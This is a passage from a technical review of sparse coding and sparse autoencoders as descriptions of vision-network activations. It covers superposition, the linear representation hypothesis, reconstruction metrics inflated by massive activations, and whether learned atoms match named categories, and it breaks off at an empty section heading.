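# How well sparse coding models describe representations in vision networks

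## What sparse coding claims about a vision network

Sparse coding describes each example in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a large, fixed collection. Neuroscientists began using it in the 1990s as a model of how the brain might encode images. More recently, researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained neural networks compute, and how) have applied it to the networks themselves. Each layer of a vision network turns an image into long lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret. Under sparse coding, each list is a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, and ideally each direction stands for something a person could name, such as fur, a vertical edge or the colour brown. If that is right, researchers can separate a network's internal description of an image into parts and study each one. This is a strong claim about how networks store information, and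 the evidence for it in vision networks is mixed.

### How a network turns an image into vectors

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an image or part of one. Most of the networks in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes one that cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image. One more token, the class token, belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

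The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer's self-attention step, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. A small feedforward network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token, so it keeps the same number of dimensions throughout.

Some later models also have a few extra tokens, called registers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens with abnormally large norms in uninformative background areas of images, where the networks had repurposed the patches for internal computation. Adding registers gave the networks separate tokens to use for that computation and removed the artifacts. The model that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Into the Rabbit Hull* keeps 261 tokens of 768 numbers each for every image: 256 for patches, four registers and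 the class token.

A convolutional network, the older design, slides small filters across the image. Each unit takes input only from a neighbourhood of the layer below, and shifting the image shifts the responses. In a vision transformer, only the feedforward step has these properties. Self-attention is global, and the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A patch token deep in a transformer can therefore carry information about both the whole scene and its own patch, and any description of tokens has to cover both.

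Four networks come up again and again:

- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the 22-layer convolutional network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*; it set the state of the art in the ImageNet recognition challenge of 2014.
- CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts by matching each image to its own text.
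- DINOv2 is a vision transformer with a billion parameters. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on curated images without labels and then distilled it into smaller models, which learn to imitate the large one.
- DINOv3 extends the same recipe to 7 billion parameters. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, added a training phase to stop the patch tokens of large models from degrading over long runs.

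### From natural images to a network's activations

The idea behind sparse coding predates these networks. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He compared the relays to an editor who rejects a story because it has already run elsewhere.

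In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned a version of this idea into an algorithm. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small images. They then minimized the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that is larger when activity is spread across many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest.

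The learned basis functions looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision in mammals, respond to much the same patterns. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, produces patterns spread over the whole patch, most of which don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. The sparse code left a squared error of 10% of the image variance. The algorithm also allowed more basis functions than the data has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined this overcomplete case in more detail.

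All of this concerned pixels and the earliest stage of vision. Olshausen and Field said that neurons at later stages respond in highly nonlinear ways that their model did not explain. The deeper layers of a trained network are closer to those later stages, so the model's success in 1996 does not automatically carry over to them.

Researchers tried sparse coding on vision networks because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes an early description of these neurons as "strange mixtures of ideas". Many other neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 each detect one thing, such as curves of a given orientation.

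*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network could therefore store far more than $d$ features by giving each its own direction, an arrangement called superposition. Features with overlapping directions would interfere, so that when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, collisions are rare and interference does little harm.

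Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks. Superposition is also only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. In a transformer, there is a simpler reason to look beyond single coordinates. One can rotate the space of token representations, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a network that behaves identically,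 so the original axes have no special status. A convolutional layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron axes special and may be part of why InceptionV1 has so many clean neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If features are directions and few of them are active at once, then finding them is the problem of 1996 again, with activations in place of image patches. Fel and colleagues state the assumption formally. An activation $a \in \mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies the linear representation hypothesis if

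$$a = zD,$$

where the $c$ rows of the matrix $D$ are the atoms of a dictionary, each of length one, and $z$ is the code, a list of $c$ coefficients. Three conditions apply:

1. Overcompleteness: $c \gg d$.
2. Quasi-orthogonality: $\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} |D_i D_j^{\top}| \leq \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. Sparsity: at most $k$ coefficients of $z$ are non-zero, with $k \ll c$.

The coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is 0 when all atoms are perpendicular to each other and 1 when two of them point in the same or opposite directions.

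An overcomplete dictionary can never reach zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the classical lower limit, the Welch–Rankin bound, which in this notation is

$$\mu(D) \geq \sqrt{\frac{c-d}{d(c-1)}}.$$

The dictionary that Fel and colleagues learned from DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, for which the bound is about 0.036, or an angle of 88 degrees. Fitting that many atoms into that many dimensions therefore does not by itself require any of them to overlap strongly. If atoms in a learned dictionary do overlap strongly, the cause is probably the activations or the training method.

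Low coherence and sparsity together allow a simple readout to recover the active features from an activation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a readout that takes the inner product of the activation with every atom, subtracts a small constant, and sets negative results to zero. They proved that if features are either on or off, and the atoms have low coherence and cover the space evenly, this recovers exactly which features are on for nearly all random codes with up to the order of $d/\log c$ active features. For certain ideally spread dictionaries, it works for *every* code with up to the order of $\sqrt{d}$ active features. One layer of a neural network can compute this readout, so later layers could in principle use features stored this way.

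An experiment can test less of the hypothesis than the list of conditions suggests, because the researcher usually picks both $c$ and $k$ before training. The experiment can then measure only the error at that choice and the coherence of the learned dictionary. The definition also fixes no values for $k$ and $\varepsilon$, and real activations never satisfy $a = zD$ exactly, so the hypothesis holds to a greater or lesser degree.

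Many verbal statements of the hypothesis also claim that each atom matches a concept people would recognize. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the formula does not include this claim. They consider the three conditions at most necessary, since a dictionary could meet all of them with atoms that no one can interpret. Elhage and colleagues had already hesitated to define features as things humans understand, because a network might represent a useful property that people have not yet discovered. Whether atoms match human concepts is therefore a separate empirical question, and answering it requires human judges or a stand-in for them.

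### Sparse autoencoders

Olshausen and Field found the coefficients for each image by running an optimization until it settled. That is slow for the hundreds of millions of tokens in a large image collection. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the optimization with an encoder that computes the code in one step. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as a baseline, written here with row vectors,

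$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a - b)W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = zD + b,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the dictionary $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It pushes many of them to zero, but it also shrinks the others, which makes the reconstruction worse. Longer atoms with smaller coefficients would give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty, so researchers fix the length of each atom at one.

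Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation, a rule called TopK. This sets the sparsity directly, but it gives a patch of blank sky as many atoms as a patch of crowded street. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest coefficients across a batch of $n$ activations, so that $k$ becomes an average. When they tested this on language models, some activations used a single atom and others more than 80. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training because the code for one input would otherwise depend on the other inputs in its batch. Fel and colleagues used BatchTopK for DINOv2.

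A practical problem with all of these is dead atoms, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues, working on language models, found that up to 90% of atoms died when they took no countermeasures. Their remedy included an extra loss term that trains dead atoms on the remaining error.

The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2},$$

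where $\bar a$ is the mean activation and the sums run over a dataset. It is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a model that does no better than always predicting the mean. One minus FVU is the familiar $R^2$. The 10% error of Olshausen and Field corresponds to an FVU of 0.1, measured on pixels.

### A worked example

Take three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

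Any two atoms have a cosine of $-\tfrac12$, so the coherence is $\tfrac12$, which equals the Welch–Rankin bound for three atoms in two dimensions. Suppose the activation is $a = 0.9\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 = (0.8,\ 0.173)$.

With $k = 1$, the inner products of $a$ with the three atoms are $0.8$, $-0.25$ and $-0.55$. Keeping the largest gives the code $(0.8, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction $(0.8, 0)$. The squared error is $0.173^2 = 0.03$, about 4.5% of the squared length of $a$, which is $0.67$. FVU is the same ratio computed over a dataset, with lengths measured from the mean.

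With $k = 2$, the code $(0.9, 0.2, 0)$ has no error, but inner products with the atoms do not recover it. Atom $d_2$ is present, yet its inner product is negative because interference from its overlap with the much stronger $d_1$ outweighs its own contribution. A trained encoder has its own weights and can do better, but a single linear map followed by a threshold cannot give the exact code at every point of this plane. A bad FVU may therefore come from the encoder even when a good sparse code exists.

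The three atoms sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to every coefficient of $(0.9, 0.2, 0)$ gives $(1.4, 0.7, 0.5)$ without changing the activation. The code is unique only because of the rule that at most two coefficients may be positive and none may be negative. The atoms come from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who read them as red, green and blue. On that reading, the first code is a dark red and the second a medium salmon, and the rule allows only the dark red. It also excludes white, which, like salmon, needs all three colours.

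The perfect fit at $k = 2$ is not evidence for sparse coding, because two of these atoms can be combined to reach any point in the plane. The same thing happens in 768 dimensions as $k$ approaches 768, so only fits at a much smaller $k$ are informative.

### Fit, reality and use

A sparse code can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep three questions apart.

FVU measures how well the model fits for a given number of atoms and a given $k$, but a low value doesn't show that the model has found structure. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited atoms and $k = 1$ would reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering atoms densely through the space, without finding any structure. An FVU score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of an alternative that uses the same number of atoms and the same $k$.

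An atom might reflect how the network organizes information, or it might be a by-product of the fitting. Fel and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe ordinary SAEs as producing inconsistent atoms from one training run to the next, which is hard to reconcile with each atom being a fixed component of the network. If activations lie on a manifold (a smooth, possibly curved surface), many atoms can also fit them well by each covering a piece of it, even though the network has no such pieces.

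Testing whether the network uses the atoms requires an intervention, such as replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4, a language model, with an SAE of 16 million atoms. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0% and leaving them unchanged counts as 100%. They also compared the modified model with models given less training, and it performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer the second measure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the first.

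## How much of the activations sparse codes reconstruct

Researchers who train SAEs on vision encoders usually get low reconstruction errors, often a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) below 0.15 with about 30 active atoms per token. Some of these errors are misleadingly low because, in several vision transformers, a few tokens with very large norms make up much of the variance and are easy to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports an FVU of 0.013 in one layer of DINOv2, but the SAE left 34% of the variance outside a single dominant direction unexplained.

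### Twelve encoders with about 30 active atoms

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch tokens from twelve vision transformers. They set $k = 30$ and used 32 times as many atoms as the tokens have dimensions, which gives 24,576 atoms for the smallest CLIP model and 32,768 for the two larger ones. They trained on four random patch tokens from each of the more than one million images in the ImageNet-1K training set and measured reconstruction error on the validation set.

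Besides CLIP and DINOv2, the encoders include SigLIP2, which like CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DeiT3, which learned from labelled images. Ro and colleagues also scored outlier tokens separately, identifying them with a norm threshold chosen for each encoder. These are the high-norm patch tokens that Darcet and colleagues described. The mean cosine in the table is the cosine between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens.

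| Encoder | Layer | FVU | Mean cosine | Active atoms | FVU, outlier tokens | Active atoms, outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | last | 0.099 | 0.923 | 30.2 | 0.021 | 13.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | last | 0.176 | 0.873 | 29.3 | 0.042 | 14.2 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | last | 0.115 | 0.913 | 29.7 | 0.028 | 16.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 11th of 12 | 0.039 | 0.911 | 29.4 | 0.001 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 23rd of 24 | 0.115 | 0.917 | 30.4 | 0.001 | 15.3 |
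| DINOv2-G | last | 0.062 | 0.912 | 30.7 | 0.002 | 28.7 |
| DeiT3-S | 10th | 0.123 | 0.941 | 32.1 | 0.081 | 20.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 9th | 0.215 | 0.900 | 32.3 | 0.101 | 10.2 |
| DeiT3-L | 18th | 0.170 | 0.930 | 31.5 | 0.096 | 16.1 |
| SigLIP2-B | last | 0.030 | 0.948 | 30.0 | 0.001 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP2-L | last | 0.042 | 0.925 | 29.6 | 0.001 | 13.6 |
| SigLIP2-G | last | 0.116 | 0.918 | 30.1 | 0.001 | 10.2 |

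At face value, about 30 atoms out of tens of thousands explain between 78.5% and 97% of the variance in the activations. That would strongly support sparse coding, at least as a description of the data.

### Larger residuals for whole images

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, got much larger errors from some of the same model families. They wanted to explain why different networks arrive at similar representations. Their proposal is that all of them encode the same sparse relation between objects and attributes, and do so linearly. To test it they trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, here one vector for each whole image, scaled to length one. The images came from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. With 8,192 atoms, they report these residuals for the image encoders (MAE and BEiT are transformers that learned by predicting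 hidden parts of images):

| Image encoder | $k=32$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| DINOv2-large | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.322 |
| MAE-large | 0.339 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| SigLIP2-base | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.240 |
| CLIP-L/14 (OpenAI) | 0.369 | 0.320 | 0.272 |
| BEiT-large | 0.454 | 0.415 | 0.370 |

Sparse codes reconstructed captions more accurately than images. At $k = 32$, the residual for SigLIP2-base was 0.208 for text embeddings and 0.341 for image embeddings. Bangachev and colleagues allow images more active atoms than captions in their main experiments, because an image contains more information than a one-sentence caption.

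They describe the residuals as small and take them to justify their theory's assumption that each object has few attributes compared with the size of the dictionary. For images, the residuals seem to be weak support for this assumption. If a typical photograph had about 32 attributes, the error should fall quickly until $k$ reaches 32 and then level off. For DINOv2-base, it falls by 0.044 when $k$ doubles from 32 to 64, and by another 0.047 from 64 to 128, so the errors give no sign of a typical number of attributes in this range.

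Bangachev and colleagues prove that if a model's noise is small enough, the number of attributes two objects share nearly determines whether the model places them close together. Their proof requires the noise to be at most a third of the embedding's length, even if the atoms don't overlap. At $k = 128$, all but one of their twelve image encoders fall under that limit if the residual is the length of the error vector, though some only just, and none do if it is the squared length. The residuals do little to support the theory, but a failure to meet the limit would not refute it, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and an SAE can miss the best sparse code.

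### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

DINOv2-base has an FVU of 0.039 in one table and a residual of 0.392 in the other, with nearly the same number of active atoms. Several differences between the experiments would widen this gap. Ro and colleagues used three times as many atoms for this model and a much larger collection of images. They also encoded patch tokens, whereas the other experiment encoded image embeddings, which may take more atoms because each one summarizes a whole scene. The measures may also differ, because FVU is relative to the variance around the mean and the residual may not be.

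Scaling every vector to length one may matter most, because it makes every image count equally. In an FVU computed on raw tokens, a token whose vector is ten times as long as another's can contribute a hundred times as much to both the error and the variance. An SAE that reconstructs the long tokens well will therefore have a low FVU, almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

The encoder table hints that this is happening. DINOv2-L has three times the FVU of DINOv2-B, yet its mean cosine is slightly *higher*. If an activation and its reconstruction have a cosine of $c$, the squared error is at least $1 - c^2$ of the activation's squared length. For $c = 0.911$, the mean for DINOv2-B, that comes to 17%, over four times the FVU of 3.9%. The outlier tokens probably make up the difference. They are long, and their own FVU is 0.001 even though the SAE spends only seven atoms on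 each of them. The mean cosine gives all tokens equal weight, so a small number of outliers barely affects it. (It has a weakness of its own, because any component that all tokens share raises it unless someone subtracts that component first.)

### How massive activations inflate the score

Massive activations are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They spread the activations so far along one direction that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, can account for nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan calculated how large this effect is.

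Let $v$ be a vector of length one along PC1, $w_1$ the share of the total variance $V$ that lies along it, and $e = a - \hat a$ the reconstruction error. Splitting the error into a part along $v$ and a part $e_\perp$ perpendicular to it gives, by Pythagoras,

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = (e \cdot v)^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2 .$$

The variance splits the same way, into $w_1 V$ along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ outside it. Averaging the error over the dataset and dividing by $V$,

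$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}(e\cdot v)^2}{V} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}{V} = w_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}(e\cdot v)^2}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}{(1-w_1)V},$$

and the two fractions on the right are the FVU along PC1 and the FVU of everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

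The SAEs they trained reconstruct a dominant PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, leaving

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

Most of the paper's experiments use language models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the content. The vision experiment uses three BatchTopK SAEs, trained from different random starting points on patch tokens from block 8 (of 12, counting from zero) of DINOv2-base without registers. Each SAE has 6,144 atoms, with an average of 32 active. The images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs.

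PC1 held 96.19% of the variance in these tokens, and the largest token norm was 57 times the median. The total FVU was 0.0131. Dividing this by the share of variance outside PC1, $1 - 0.9619 = 0.0381$, gives a predicted content FVU of 0.344, close to the measured 0.343. An SAE with a single atom could reach a total FVU of 0.038 in this layer by reproducing PC1 exactly and predicting the mean for everything else. That score would be better than those of eleven of the twelve encoders in the table above.

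Registers remove most of the inflation. Delisle and Tan repeated the experiment on a version of DINOv2-base trained with four registers. They also added a register to the original network at test time, using a method from Jiang and colleagues that finds the neurons responsible for the long patch tokens and moves their output into the extra token. The last column of the table below gives the share of atoms with a close match (cosine above 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different starting point.

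| Condition | PC1 share of variance | Longest token / median | Total FVU | Content FVU | Atoms matched across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2-base | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 | 28.8% |
| Random direction bypassed | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.344 | 28.5% |
| PC1 bypassed | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 16.6% |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 | 25.3% |
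| Test-time register, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 13.8% |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 15.9% |

Moving the output of 50 neurons, without changing the network's weights, raises the FVU about thirtyfold, from 0.013 to 0.415, but raises the content FVU by only a quarter. The higher FVU is closer to the error on ordinary patches, and the increase doesn't mean that DINOv2's features became thirty times less sparse. The original network's content FVU may also be somewhat too low, since the long tokens could dominate a few other directions besides PC1 and be easy to reconstruct there too. That would explain why the content FVU rises when the long tokens disappear, although moving the neurons' output also changes the activations in other ways.

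The 0.43 estimate comes from a small experiment, and a bigger SAE trained on more images would probably do better. The experiment used 512 training images, or about 130,000 patch tokens, while Ro and colleagues used around 5 million tokens and, for the same model, four times as many atoms. The ratio between total and content error is more reliable, because it follows from the variance of the activations and hardly depends on the SAE.

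### Correcting for the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose bypassing PC1 as a correction. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction, because the network depends on it. In language models this reduced content error by 0.8% to 33.9%. In DINOv2 the error was 0.344 when they bypassed a random direction and 0.333 when they bypassed PC1, a reduction of about 3%. So in vision the bypass hardly improves the fit and is mainly useful for measuring it accurately.

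In language models, the 50 atoms whose removal does the most damage are often specific to one training run, because PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition and each run builds it from a different set of atoms. Bypassing PC1 raised the share of these top atoms that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Delisle and Tan did not rank atoms by importance in DINOv2, so they showed this benefit only in language models.

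Among all active atoms in DINOv2, the bypass lowered the share with a close match from 28.8% to 16.6%, while the median cosine between an atom and its best match rose slightly, from 0.395 to 0.419. One possible reason for the drop is that atoms pointing partly along PC1 resemble each other for that reason alone. If so, the 28.8% figure overstated how reproducible the dictionary was, much as the FVU overstated how well it fit.

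### What fit is good enough

A content FVU as high as 0.3 or 0.4 may not matter, because the network might not need the missing part. Researchers often use a fixed cut-off to decide whether a reconstruction is good enough. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for instance, describes TopK SAEs for every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images, all selected for an FVU below 0.15. In a layer like the one Delisle and Tan measured, an SAE that had learned only PC1 would meet that cut-off.

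Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested how far $R^2$ can fall before performance on vision tasks drops. They quantized activations from DINOv3 more and more coarsely, rounding the values to fewer and fewer levels. At each step they computed the $R^2$ between the original and quantized activations and passed the quantized ones to a frozen linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor that predicts directly from the activations. Image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly suffered until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These limits correspond to FVUs of about 0.2 and 0.1.

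Most of the twelve encoders look fine by these limits, with eleven below an FVU of 0.2 and five below 0.1. But the content FVU of DINOv2-base is far above both limits, and so is the total FVU of the version with registers. It isn't obvious whether the limits should be compared with total or content FVU. They apply to total $R^2$ in DINOv3, but in a network where PC1 holds 96% of the variance, a reconstruction could lose all of the content and still have an $R^2$ of 0.96. A limit for such a network would have to apply to the content alone.

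Quantization and SAEs also make different kinds of error. Quantization error depends little on what the image shows, whereas an SAE loses whatever its atoms fail to cover, which could be a rare object or a fine spatial detail that some task needs. Two reconstructions with the same $R^2$ can therefore reduce task performance by different amounts, so the limits are only a rough guide.

$R^2$ alone is also not enough to rank competing methods. Fel and colleagues found that on DINOv3 it rises with a larger dictionary, more active units, and units that span several dimensions rather than one, so they compare methods by description length instead. Random baselines address a related problem by showing how much of a score an SAE could get without learning anything meaningful.

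### Replacing activations with reconstructions

A more direct test is to run the network on the reconstructions, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which answers questions about images by feeding the output of a CLIP encoder into a language model. They trained SAEs on tokens from captioned images at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the language model. The SAEs had about 32,000 atoms, of which about five were active on average.

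Replacing the activations of all image tokens in a vision-language model with reconstructions from sparse codes lowered accuracy only slightly on three benchmarks of questions about images. When the activations of the text tokens were also replaced, accuracy fell to nearly chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

The first result is encouraging, given how few atoms were active, but another experiment in the same paper weakens it. Rajaram and colleagues set the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and found that after layer 12 this had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. The information needed for the description has apparently moved to the text tokens by then, so a poor reconstruction of the image tokens at later layers might do just as little harm. The activations also all come from LLaVA-NeXT's language model, after CLIP has processed the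 image, so the test doesn't show whether CLIP could do without the part of its own activations that an SAE misses.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* links SAE atoms across layers into a graph and looks for a circuit, a small set of atoms that accounts for the network's prediction on an image. A faithfulness score measures how much of the target class's advantage over other classes the circuit preserves, with an empty circuit scoring 0% and the full graph 100%. Across circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images, faithfulness averaged 94.1% for the transformer trained on labels, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits made of individual neurons scored 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, respectively.

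Atoms are clearly better units than neurons for this purpose. But the full graph also includes a node for the SAE's reconstruction error in each layer, so these percentages do not measure how much accuracy the network would keep if it ran on reconstructions alone.

The part of the activations that sparse codes don't reconstruct may be useful. Ro and colleagues divided the atoms of each CLIP model into two groups by shifting an image's crop by one patch and checking whether each atom's activity stayed on the same content. They then subtracted the contribution of the stable, local atoms from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on the remainder. For CLIP-L/14, this removed the contribution of 27,887 of the 32,768 atoms. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 78.3%, and accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.9% for the version of the model with larger input images. But the segmentation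 score for CLIP-L/14 fell from 26.7 to 13.9.

Ro and colleagues attribute the surviving accuracy to the other atoms, which respond to the wider context. They may be right, but subtracting a group of atoms from the original activation also leaves behind whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which a probe can use too. Running the same probes on that reconstruction error alone would separate the two explanations.

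### Unfamiliar inputs

Rajaram and colleagues suspect that their SAEs failed on text tokens because the benchmark questions were unlike the captions in the training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mismatch in language models in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos and then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, the sparse code for its layer 6 activations used nearly 30% more atoms than for clean text. They also report that unfamiliar inputs often raise the reconstruction error.

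They used SAEs with an L1 penalty, which lets the number of active atoms grow. An SAE with a fixed $k$ cannot activate more atoms, so more of the difficulty should appear as error. They did not test vision models, and whether unusual images have the same effect has yet to be tested. Ro and colleagues, like Delisle and Tan, measured error on images from the same collections they had trained on, so their figures may understate the error on medical scans, drawings or other images unlike everyday photographs.

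## Whether the learned features are real and meaningful

SAE atoms in vision networks often respond to things people can name, such as whales, koalas or tree branches, and do so far more often than individual neurons do. This is the main evidence that sparse coding finds meaningful parts of a network's representations. But when researchers build artificial data from known features, several kinds of SAE miss most of those features even though they reconstruct the data fairly well. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn largely different atoms.

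### Atoms that match named categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared atoms with WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes. In WordNet a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, and a corgi is a kind of dog. For each atom they took the set $C$ of classes that activate it and found the narrowest concept $h$ that includes them all. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$, then

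$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}.$$

An atom scores 1 if it responds to every kind of whale in ImageNet and to nothing else, but close to 0 if it responds to one whale and one teapot, because only a very broad concept includes both.

They trained SAEs on the class token at all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and got these counts:

| Directions | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
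|---|---|---|---|
| SAE atoms | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

There were one-eighth as many original units as atoms. If the units matched concepts as often as the atoms do, about 60 of them would have passed 0.99, but none did, so the units and atoms really do differ. Fewer than one unit would have passed at the random vectors' rate, so the counts don't show that the original units are any worse than random directions.

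Only about one atom in a thousand passed. An atom that responds to a single class scores 1 automatically, and it is unclear how many of the 479 do so. At least some respond to more than one class, since layer 36 alone had 90 atoms that perfectly covered a group of several classes, including groups for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. A meaningful atom can also score low. For example, an atom that detects stripes could be meaningful but would score low because WordNet doesn't group animals and shirts by pattern.

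Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on SAE codes in place of the original activations and tested them on four image sets that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.5% on newly collected photographs, from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen to be hard to classify. It fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. CLIP improved on two of the four sets, and ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, got worse on all of them. The gains are small, and a code with eight times as many numbers as the activation might help a linear classifier even if the atoms were meaningless. However, SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same accuracy as the original activations, which suggests that sparsity contributed to the gains.

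### Whether an atom's images look alike

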